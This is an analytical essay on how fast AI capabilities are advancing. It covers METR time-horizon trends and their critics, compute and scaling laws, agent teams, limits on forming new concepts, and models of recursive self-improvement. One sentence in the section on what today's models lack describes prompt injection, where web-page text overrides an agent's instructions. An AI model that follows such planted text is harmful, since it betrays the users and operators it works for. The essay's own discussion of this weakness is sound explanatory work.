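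Part of the apparent speed-up in early 2026 came from the change of tasks. The revised set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. But the doubling time since 2024 had already fallen to 109 days on the old tasks, so the trend sped up on both sets, and the choice of tasks mainly affects the size of the speed-up.

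The table shows some of the horizons. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports the figure for Claude Mythos Preview and notes METR's warning that measurements at that level are noisy.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
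| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours | very uncertain |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | very uncertain |

If a horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. Doubling every 7 months multiplies it by about 3.3, and doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by about 10. A horizon of 16 hours would grow in a year to about 52 hours at the slower rate and about 160 hours, a month of full-time work, at the faster one. Astra came out roughly five months after Mythos Preview. In five months, 16 hours would grow to 26 hours at the slower rate and 42 at the faster one. Astra's horizon of a working week therefore fits the faster rate, though the two models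 were tested on different sets of tasks.

Other measures also show faster progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dates the change to April 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian technology press report, says that Epoch AI estimates growth of 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam mentions a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months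 at 16.4. The rule comes from models that METR had tested, so this is only partly an independent check. METR's separate study of Anthropic put the company's pace at very roughly double that of earlier years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

### Weak points in the measure

METR's equation assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used METR's results for 26 models to fit a spline, a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, meaning that half-hour tasks were barely harder for the models than two-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes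 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On all twelve scores the two researchers calculated, the curve predicted results on tasks outside the fitting data better than METR's straight line did.

This matters less for the recent trend than one might expect, because the flat stretch mostly affects models of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason to expect the same trend for tasks longer than those in METR's set, which went up to about 30 hours. If month-long tasks were barely harder for models than week-long ones, the horizon could jump from a week to a month with little real improvement. If difficulty rose unusually steeply over that range, the horizon could stall while models kept getting better.

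Estimates for the strongest models also depend on very few tasks. The early 2026 set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. As models solved most of the set, small decisions about the analysis began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues has longer tasks, but its title still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

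When growth is this fast, an error in the level of the horizons shifts the timeline fairly little. If every horizon on the chart were ten times too long, models would reach any given true horizon about 3.3 doublings later than the chart implies, which is 12 months at the faster rate and 23 months at the slower one. The doubling time would stay the same. It would change if the error grew with task length, for instance if METR's experts overestimated the longest tasks by a larger factor than the short ones.

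Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that the tasks are contrived. METR acknowledges most of the differences he lists between its tasks and real work. In the tasks, a program scores every result, models don't have to work with or against anyone else, resources are rarely limited, and few mistakes have lasting consequences. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, because models with longer horizons take on larger real programming jobs. His criticism is stronger when people apply the horizons to other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which the time a task took humans was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed at it. One study covered video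 understanding, and the other covered a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that 50% success is a low bar and doesn't measure reliability. Opus 4.5 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people about five hours, but it reaches 80% success only on tasks that take them about 27 minutes. Most employers wouldn't give five-hour tasks to someone who fails half of them.

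A model at its 50% horizon is closer to one that dependably does about half of the tasks and dependably fails the rest than to one with an even chance on each task. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If each attempt were an independent draw from METR's curve, this would have happened in only about 60% of cases. This consistency makes the model much more useful, if users can learn which tasks it can do.

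The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may also be shrinking. Naam gives the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview as 4 hours, about a quarter of its 50% horizon, whereas for Opus 4.5 the ratio was nearly one to eleven. This is weak evidence, though, because METR's curve has too few parameters to fit the 80% horizon separately. As METR (2026) explained, doing better on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% figure. Such a curve can also give implausible results far from its middle. For example, the curve for Opus 4.5 puts its 99% horizon at about seven seconds.

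### Success on real work inside AI companies

AI companies can now compare these results with how well agents do work given to them by the companies' own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

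Success varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor the training of a model, 35% of requests to launch a training run and 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models for users. By broader category, the rates were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. This could bias the trend in either direction, since researchers may give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them more, or stop giving them tasks they have learned agents do badly.

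Naam uses the figures from OpenAI, and similar ones from Google, to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading about real work. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The task lengths estimated by converting benchmark scores into METR's terms are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

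Some of the gap arises because METR bases its hours on skilled programmers who are new to the problem. Naam notes that a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster, so a job that METR would count as ten hours might take the OpenAI researcher who delegates it one hour. But a tenfold difference can't account for a factor of 33, and it doesn't explain why the gap would grow.

The obvious reply to Naam is that success on real work is rising quickly too. OpenAI's figures allow a rough test of both claims. Suppose that tasks in the shorter group take 2.8 hours and those in the longer group take 5.7, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and fit METR's equation through the two success rates for each month. The 50% horizon is then about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which means a doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon, by contrast, is about 13 minutes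 in March and 16 in October, so it hardly moved. (Two points per curve is very little data, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range that the points cover, though the October one happens to match Naam's.)

Both sides may be right, because on real research work agents seem to have become much better at tasks they used to fail without becoming much more dependable on short ones. One likely reason is that some failures have little to do with how long a task is. An unclear request can ruin a ten-minute task as easily as a ten-hour one, and a better model may not help if nobody has specified what the researcher wants.

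How much this matters depends on the task. A comment on *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, points out that users need a higher chance of success when results are hard to verify or failures are serious. An engineer with a good set of tests can let an agent try a five-hour repair, discard the attempt if it fails and still save time. A 50% failure rate would be unacceptable for a ship or a weapon. For work that is easy to check, Naam's 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current rate and three years at the older one. There is less evidence that agents are catching up at all on work that is hard to check or where failures are serious.

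Open-ended research is a harder test than either of these, because nobody can say in advance what a correct result looks like. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, a team based at Princeton asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Frontier agents then had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. These researchers reviewed the resulting papers and unambiguously rejected both.

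The agents' proposals impressed the reviewers, but the agents quickly dropped them based on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within a day, responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach, and stopped before spending half of their budget for model use. Two papers is a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the length of the task didn't cause the failures, since the agents had time left over. METR's November results fit this pattern. Newsroom America reports that models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

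### What drives the improvement

Extending a trend is safer when its causes are known and likely to continue. Researchers usually describe the causes in terms of effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms that get more capability from the same calculation. Genewein and colleagues break its growth down into three factors. Hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much calculation per dollar each year, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times a year, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. An efficiency gain of 3 means that developers can reach last year's performance with a third of last year's compute. Together the factors give

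1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to tenfold a year. Three more years at that rate would mean a thousand times as much effective compute.

The figure for algorithms is the least certain of the three. Researchers can look up chip prices, but to measure algorithmic progress they have to estimate how much compute an older method would have needed to match a newer one. Genewein and colleagues cite a more recent estimate of about sixfold a year, which would raise the total to more than twentyfold.

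The choice between these estimates also affects how much of the growth in effective compute is credited to algorithms. Growth rates multiply, so a fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they account for about 45% of the growth, spending for 38% and hardware for 17%. If they improve sixfold, their share is 58%. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, which fits the higher estimate better. Marcus, a sceptic, thinks much of the recent advance probably comes from tools around the model, such as programs that run and check its code, and not from making models bigger.

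If Kaplan is right, a slowdown in spending would hurt less than many people assume. With no growth in spending at all, better hardware and threefold algorithmic gains would still increase effective compute 4.5 times a year. (This assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace, which is doubtful, because researchers need compute to test new ideas.)

Nobody has a reliable formula for predicting capability from effective compute. Effective compute and time horizons have both grown about tenfold a year since 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* cautions that the match could easily be a coincidence. Genewein and colleagues think that steady exponential growth in effective compute might produce anything from linear to exponential growth in capability.

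The recent pace could be temporary. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it may have come from the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which at first used only a small part of training compute. If reinforcement learning started at 1% of the total and grew tenfold a year relative to the rest, it would take up about half of the compute budget after two years and about 90% after three. From then on, it could grow hardly any faster than the budget itself. The post predicted a return towards seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time from November 2026 is evidence against an early slowdown, though a fit over many months can hide a recent change.

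We can't tell from the chart alone how long the trend will last. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four different curves to METR's data and found that they matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. To illustrate how similar curves can diverge, if a 16-hour horizon first doubles in 3.6 months, each later doubling could take the same time, 10% longer than the last, or 10% less. After six months, the horizon would be 51, 49 or 53 hours respectively, and no existing test could tell these apart. After two years, it would be about 1,600, 660 or 22,000 hours, or roughly ten months, four months or eleven years of full-time work.

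Testing such predictions directly will be slow. METR would need about ten months to time even one engineer on a 1,600-hour task, and if the trend held steady, the horizon would have grown another sevenfold by the time the engineer finished.

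## What technical routes could lead from present systems to AGI and ASI?

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI. Developers could scale up models, data and compute, find better methods, or organise many AI systems into groups that achieve more than any member could alone. AI systems could also do the research that leads to better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The routes can run in parallel, and progress on one often helps another. For example, cheaper compute lets a company train a larger model and run more copies of it. Developers already use early forms of all four routes, so they are also a reasonable guide to how present systems might reach AGI.

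### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to past training runs and use to predict the loss of larger ones. In its simplest form it is

L = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute used in training, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. L₀ is the loss that would remain however much compute developers used, because text is partly unpredictable.

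Adding compute brings poor returns. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, said on the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. This implies that b is about 0.05, so ten times as much compute removes only about 11% of the error above the floor. Scaling has still been a huge success, and Ord calls this contrast the "scaling paradox" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*.

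Part of the explanation is that small changes in loss can go with large changes in ability. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that, on a fixed set of test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.99 and GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* adds that OpenAI's breakthroughs on open mathematics problems began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. The difference between the original ChatGPT and a system that settles questions mathematicians had left open for decades is then ten percentage points, though the later model also had far more training after pretraining.

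Scaling laws don't predict which abilities will appear. OpenAI says it was not at all clear beforehand what its models could do at each level of loss. It expects further abilities to emerge at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Free Press Journal notes that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

Loss also misses some kinds of progress. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they came out almost three years apart. The improvement between them must have come almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models. Someone tracking only loss would have concluded in 2025 that progress at OpenAI had stopped. Since GPT-5.3, the loss has fallen steeply again. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly a measurement artifact,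 but Mowshowitz doubts this.

### Many fast copies

Developers can also scale up by running more copies of a model they already have. This is much easier with digital systems than with people, and Genewein and colleagues list several advantages that grow with more compute:

- Today's models can read several books in seconds.
- More compute lets a system think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once.
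- Its working memory can be far larger than a person's, and it can memorise large parts of the internet.
- It can move to a newer or more efficient computer.
- Its owner can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and can pause it or restore it from a backup.
- Identical copies can share experience directly, even the changes to parameters that one copy's learning produces.

Many fast copies of an AI might together amount to ASI even if no copy is smarter than a human expert. Genewein and colleagues' standard for ASI is doing in one year roughly what 20,000 experts would do in ten. A data centre running 20,000 expert-level copies at ten times human speed would supply that much labour. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to see how millions or billions of fast human-level copies could fall short of ASI. They cite an estimate that the number of AI copies the world can run grows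 about 25-fold a year. At that rate, 1,000 copies would become 625,000 in two years.

The argument is good, but it assumes that the copies are experts and that they can divide the work between them. AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it may not meet the first assumption, because it only has to match the median person at most tasks, and no number of people with an average knowledge of physics could replace a physics department. Speed is a more reliable advantage than the number of copies, because an agent that thinks ten times faster finishes its thinking in a tenth of the time even if the task can't be split.

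Cheap copies of AI models would matter even if the models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They call the result "cognitive industrialization", by analogy with the mechanization of manual work.

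### Running out of data and money

Larger models need more data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the model Chinchilla outperformed larger models trained on too little text, and concluded that developers should increase parameters and tokens by roughly the same factor. Because training compute is proportional to the product of the two, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for about ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, so a developer that now uses 10 trillion tokens would need about 100 trillion. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality human-written text will run out later this decade.

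Models can write unlimited text, but training on it naively makes them worse. Each generation of models tends to under-represent rare cases in its output, so the next is trained on even fewer of them. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero shows a way around this. Its neural network proposed promising moves, and a search program explored their consequences and found better ones. The network then learned to propose those better moves, which improved the next search. Language models can do something similar by spending extra compute on a problem, keeping the answers that pass a check, and training on them.

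This works only where there is a way to tell good answers from bad ones. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) argue that developers are running short of independent evidence that text is true, and that this is a bigger problem than the amount of text. They want agents to learn from commercial supply chains, where it is possible to check whether a payment cleared or a shipment arrived. Both work for Alibaba, which runs large online marketplaces, so they have an interest in that remedy. Their diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy, because AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. In those fields, the shortage of text may hardly matter. For tasks such as managing people or choosing a research direction, simulations and interaction with users could provide more data, but nobody has shown that these give a good enough signal.

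Money is also a constraint. If spending on AI hardware keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will be almost a hundred times as high in five years. Investors will pay for that only if revenue also grows enormously, and the data centres will need power, land, water and chips. Bigger clusters also spend more time moving data between chips, which wastes some of the extra hardware. But effective compute would keep growing even if spending didn't. Genewein and colleagues think cost could become a major bottleneck if progress relies on scale alone, but might be a marginal one if better methods drive it.

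### What today's models may lack

Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current recipe needs additions to reach human-level AGI. Critics say that models stop learning when training ends, can't remember a long working life, understand the physical world poorly, and inherit concepts from people instead of forming their own from raw data. Several prominent researchers have proposed different remedies.

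Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who long led AI research at Meta, thinks understanding the physical world matters most. A program that predicts video pixel by pixel wastes computation on unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's alternative, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, converts the present scene and the next one into compact descriptions and predicts one description from the other, so it can ignore the leaves and track a passing car. The main danger is that the system learns to describe every scene identically, which makes its predictions accurate but useless. LeWorldModel, a recent version that is still a long way from general intelligence, adds a penalty to prevent this and learns from raw pixels on robotics tasks, according to the newsletter *OpenAI Closes $122B Round at $852B Valuation*.

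David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 essay that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years. A problem with learning from other people's records supports their view. Suppose a model learns from doctors' notes that leave out the test results the doctors had seen. It learns to write a firm diagnosis without having seen any results. It may then treat its own diagnosis as evidence, because the firm diagnoses in its training data were based on test results. Genewein and colleagues call this self-delusion. More notes of the same kind wouldn't correct it, but an agent that ordered the tests and saw what happened to the patient could discover its mistake.

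Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview that models generalise dramatically worse than people and that the field needs new research ideas as well as scale. His goal is a system that can learn any job quickly, as a bright teenager can, rather than one that already knows every job. He suggested that copies of this system could learn different jobs and pool what they had learned, which might produce a superintelligence without any further breakthrough. He has not publicly explained how to build such a system.

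Some of the gaps narrowed in 2026. Models now take in a million tokens at once and, with the help of notes they write for themselves, complete software tasks that take a person a week. Their scores also jumped on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which is hard to explain if models can't learn anything new after training. Practice by trial and reward has begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. This is a step towards Silver and Sutton's proposal, although the practice mostly happens before release, on tasks that developers have designed.

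Learning on the job has improved less. GPT-6 Astra loses what it learns during a run unless it writes it down, and notes are a poor substitute for skill gained through practice. The evidence about ability in the physical world is weaker still, because games and software tasks barely test it.

Closing these gaps may not require a new paradigm. Reasoning, tool use and large-scale reinforcement learning were all added to the language model without replacing it, and continual learning might be too. Genewein and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to think the current approach could suffice. AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of their scale, consists roughly of a perfect predictor and a planner that uses its predictions. Pretraining a very large predictor and then teaching it to plan is a crude version of the same design. They acknowledge that this argument is neither complete nor conclusive,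 and a few faults may be inherent in the current approach. For example, models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text on a web page overrides an agent's instructions. Genewein and colleagues suggest that this may be an unavoidable property of good predictors that learned from constantly changing text.

### Teams of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report, the engineer K. Eric Drexler questioned the assumption that superintelligence would be a single agent with its own goals. He expected companies to build many AI services, each with a limited task, such as designing a circuit or checking a proof. Some services would develop new ones. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could, though no single one would need broad, long-term aims.

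Human organisations already achieve what no member could alone, and AI organisations might have some advantages over them. A human chief executive can talk to only a few people a day, so large firms need layers of managers, who lose information at every step. An AI manager could read every worker's reports in full. But human groups do well in large part because their members specialise, and copies of one model share the same knowledge and blind spots. Genewein and colleagues say that today's AI groups often gain from working in parallel rather than from specialising.

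*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team, giving each the same tools, instructions and total compute. It tested 260 combinations of model, team and task. The table shows average success rates on four of its six benchmarks.

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
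| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents, because one can read a company's filings while another looks for news, but Minecraft planning divides poorly. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall in three turns. A team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, even though every agent could already see the inventory, and it spent much of its budget on messages. Teams whose members didn't communicate did worst, succeeding only 17% of the time.

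Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. They report that teams without communication amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a manager. These figures measure the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

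The study holds total compute fixed, so it compares one agent with several on the same budget. The case for superintelligent groups assumes that the budget grows with the group. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to testing this by adding copies of one model. On reasoning tasks, accuracy peaked and then fell sharply as the group grew, while knowledge tasks tolerated more agents. Groups of small models never did better than a single small model. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that one agent with a library of skills could do about as well as a team while using far fewer tokens, until the library held too many skills that were easy to confuse.

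These results are evidence against the idea that more agents are always better, but they are weaker evidence about large groups of current models, because Kim and colleagues used models from 2025 and the copying study used even older ones. The prototype operating system built by more than 1,000 Claude agents suggests that very large groups can work when a job can be split into parts and tests can catch each agent's mistakes. In research, the limit may be how much of a problem can be split this way, which nobody has measured.

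### Can AI form new concepts?

The deepest objection to all these routes is the abstraction barrier. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because this takes an experiencing agent that connects symbols to physical reality. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the worry with a model trained only on science from before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to reach general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation, even if it had as much text as models get today.

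*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a similar argument from Max Planck's work in 1900. Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy in discrete amounts, E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. He couldn't have deduced this from classical physics, which didn't allow for it, and finding patterns in the measurements wouldn't have been enough either. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) suggests testing whether an AI given all the scientific data available up to 1905 discovers special relativity. That would be a reasonable test for ASI, but nearly every physicist alive in 1905 would have failed it, so it can't be a requirement for AGI.

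*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) tries to quantify the barrier, defining a discovery as a true statement that the training data doesn't contain. If true statements are rare enough among the unseen ones, the expected probability that a model's output is a discovery is at most about e^(−m), where m measures how rare they are. With m = 10, that is about one in 22,000. The result assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others, which would not hold for a model that reasons well. The limit also applies only to single guesses, so a model that can test 22,000 guesses overnight could still make discoveries, while one that needs a laboratory experiment for each guess would make few, if any.

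There is little direct evidence on whether an AI without a body can form new concepts or hypotheses. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) reports that a GPT-2 model trained on ordinary language failed to come up with the concept of zero but learned it quickly from a few examples. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the result is weak evidence about current models. *Abduction Without a Body* (2026) points out that a single AI that formed a real scientific hypothesis without bodily experience would refute the claim that this is impossible. If critics mean only that human concepts came from people with bodies, there is no disagreement, because language models already learn from what those people wrote.

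The mathematical discoveries of 2026 do not clearly break the barrier. Genewein and colleagues use a classification by the philosopher Margaret Boden, who distinguished new combinations of familiar ideas, exploration within an existing framework, and the creation of a new framework. They place AI's achievements to date, including its proofs of new theorems, mainly in the first two groups. People posed the Riemann hypothesis in human concepts, and Levent Alpöge chose which avenues Claude explored.

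But answering a question posed in old concepts can require new ones. Évariste Galois began developing group theory in the 1830s while working on an old question about polynomial equations. Even Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of the Riemann proof, so it is too early to say whether it contains a new concept of that kind. It would be a good sign if mathematicians extracted a definition from the proof and used it on unrelated problems.

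The proof counts strongly against one version of the barrier, on which models that learn from human work can't reason beyond what people have managed. It is much weaker evidence about whether they can form concepts from raw observations, since mathematics needs no sensors and a computer can check every step. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that sustained success in science would suggest that reasoning doesn't depend on an explicit model of the world. Successes in physics or biology would be better evidence for that than further theorems. Even if the barrier holds for each individual system, Genewein and colleagues think large groups of such systems could still become superintelligent.

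### Limits that bind even ASI

An ASI could not send signals faster than light or compute without using energy. It also couldn't predict the weather far ahead from imprecise measurements, or write a program that correctly determines whether any given program will ever stop. But we can rarely infer much from these limits about what an ASI could do in practice. Playing perfect chess, for example, would require searching more positions than any computer could examine, yet a chess program on a phone can beat the world champion.

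Some supposed limits may also be wrong. For decades, many computer scientists believed the exponential time hypothesis, which says roughly that the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations by both OpenAI and Claude among the AI results of 2026. Researchers have used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, so a correct refutation would undo those arguments.

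The need for physical experiments is probably the most important limit in practice. Cells take time to grow, and a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter how clever its designer is. If a tenth of a project's time goes to experiments that nobody can speed up, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project at most ten times faster. A cleverer researcher might need fewer experiments. Simulations might also replace some of them, but only where existing knowledge makes the simulations accurate enough to trust.

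## Can AI speed up its own development, and is it doing so?

In 1965, I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people can, and that this new machine could design a better one in turn. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast growth in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. The first step is hard to fault, but the second doesn't establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. If every generation were 10% better than the last but took twice as long to design, machines would keep improving, but more and more slowly, and there would be no intelligence explosion.

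Researchers also use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. In a note on their paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) of METR found that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI into AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research that AI does without people. A company whose engineers write training code with Claude meets the first definition but may be far from meeting the last.

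### A model of the loop

Suppose that AI systems do all of a company's AI research on a fixed stock of hardware. Let A be the level of the company's software, measured by how much useful work its AI gets out of that hardware. When A doubles, the company can run twice as many equally good AI researchers, which speeds up research. But the easy improvements are gone by then, which slows it down. A simple equation covers both effects:

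dA/dt = k × A^(1+e)

Here k sets the starting pace, and e is the gain from added research effort minus the slowdown from ideas getting harder to find. Each doubling of A takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

| e | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times | about 46 months |
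| 0 | the same | 60 months |
| −0.25 | 1.19 times | about 87 months |

With e at 0.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 93 months. No real system can do that, because software must eventually approach some limit, so the equation is only a guide to the early part of the process. The cases are hard to tell apart early on, because the second doubling takes about 10 months in the first row and 14 in the last, and a single good or bad idea could make that much difference.

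In the short run, k can matter more than e. If handing research over to AI made the first doubling take 3 months instead of 12, five doublings would take about 22 months even with e at −0.25. Progress would feel explosive even though each doubling would take longer than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a different model and adds the converse, that a system can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate.

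### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

In a 2020 paper, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors showed that research has become less productive in field after field. In their best-known example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled roughly every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry increased its research effort about 18-fold.

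This doesn't refute Good's argument. Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. If each doubling of transistors had also doubled research effort, chips would have provided far more effort than their own progress required. That didn't happen because a denser chip can't design its successor, whereas software that does research might be able to.

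Once AI supplies the research, whether software progress speeds up or slows down depends on how many times software doubles for each doubling of the research put into it. Progress accelerates if this ratio is above one and slows if it is below one. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the pace of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers behind it and concluded that the ratio is probably above one.

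In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate how much AI software would improve with each doubling of research effort. They started from an Epoch AI estimate for computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of researchers. They raised this to 4, mainly because more efficient training also allows more capable models. Then they lowered it to 1.2 because compute for experiments would no longer grow, some past ideas only worked on ever larger hardware, and easy improvements run out.

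Their middle values imply that a doubling of software speeds up research by about 23% through extra labour and slows it by about 16% because the remaining ideas are harder. The net gain is 3.5%, so e is about 0.05. Their range for the ratio, 0.4 to 3.6, corresponds to an e between about −0.45 and 0.22 if the labour effect stays fixed. Because the adjustments are so large and the result is so close to zero, it is weak evidence about whether e is positive or negative. Davidson and Houlden give only about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating at first.

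They still think there is a roughly 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. Most of that compression comes from k. In their central case, fully automating research immediately makes software progress eight times faster. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress. At eight times the pace, that would take nine months, even if e is zero.

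Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, object that all estimates of this kind rest on flawed data and models. The objection is fair, since nobody has observed AI research with a fixed amount of hardware and a rapidly growing number of researchers. Every estimate therefore extrapolates from very different conditions.

The philosopher David Thorstad made the broadest case for scepticism in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024). He argued that a prediction of sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence needs strong evidence because such growth is so rare. He expected it to end as new ideas became harder to find and as progress ran into bottlenecks and physical limits. He also argued that exponential improvements in hardware have tended to bring only linear gains in performance, for example in chess.

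The last argument depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player who gains 400 points multiplies their odds of beating any fixed opponent by ten. Linear growth in ratings is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. The rest of the objection is stronger, and Thorstad is right that defenders of the hypothesis have often assumed the growth they needed to prove. But he is arguing against a process that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A much smaller increase would still be disruptive, and even if growth must end, it may not end soon.

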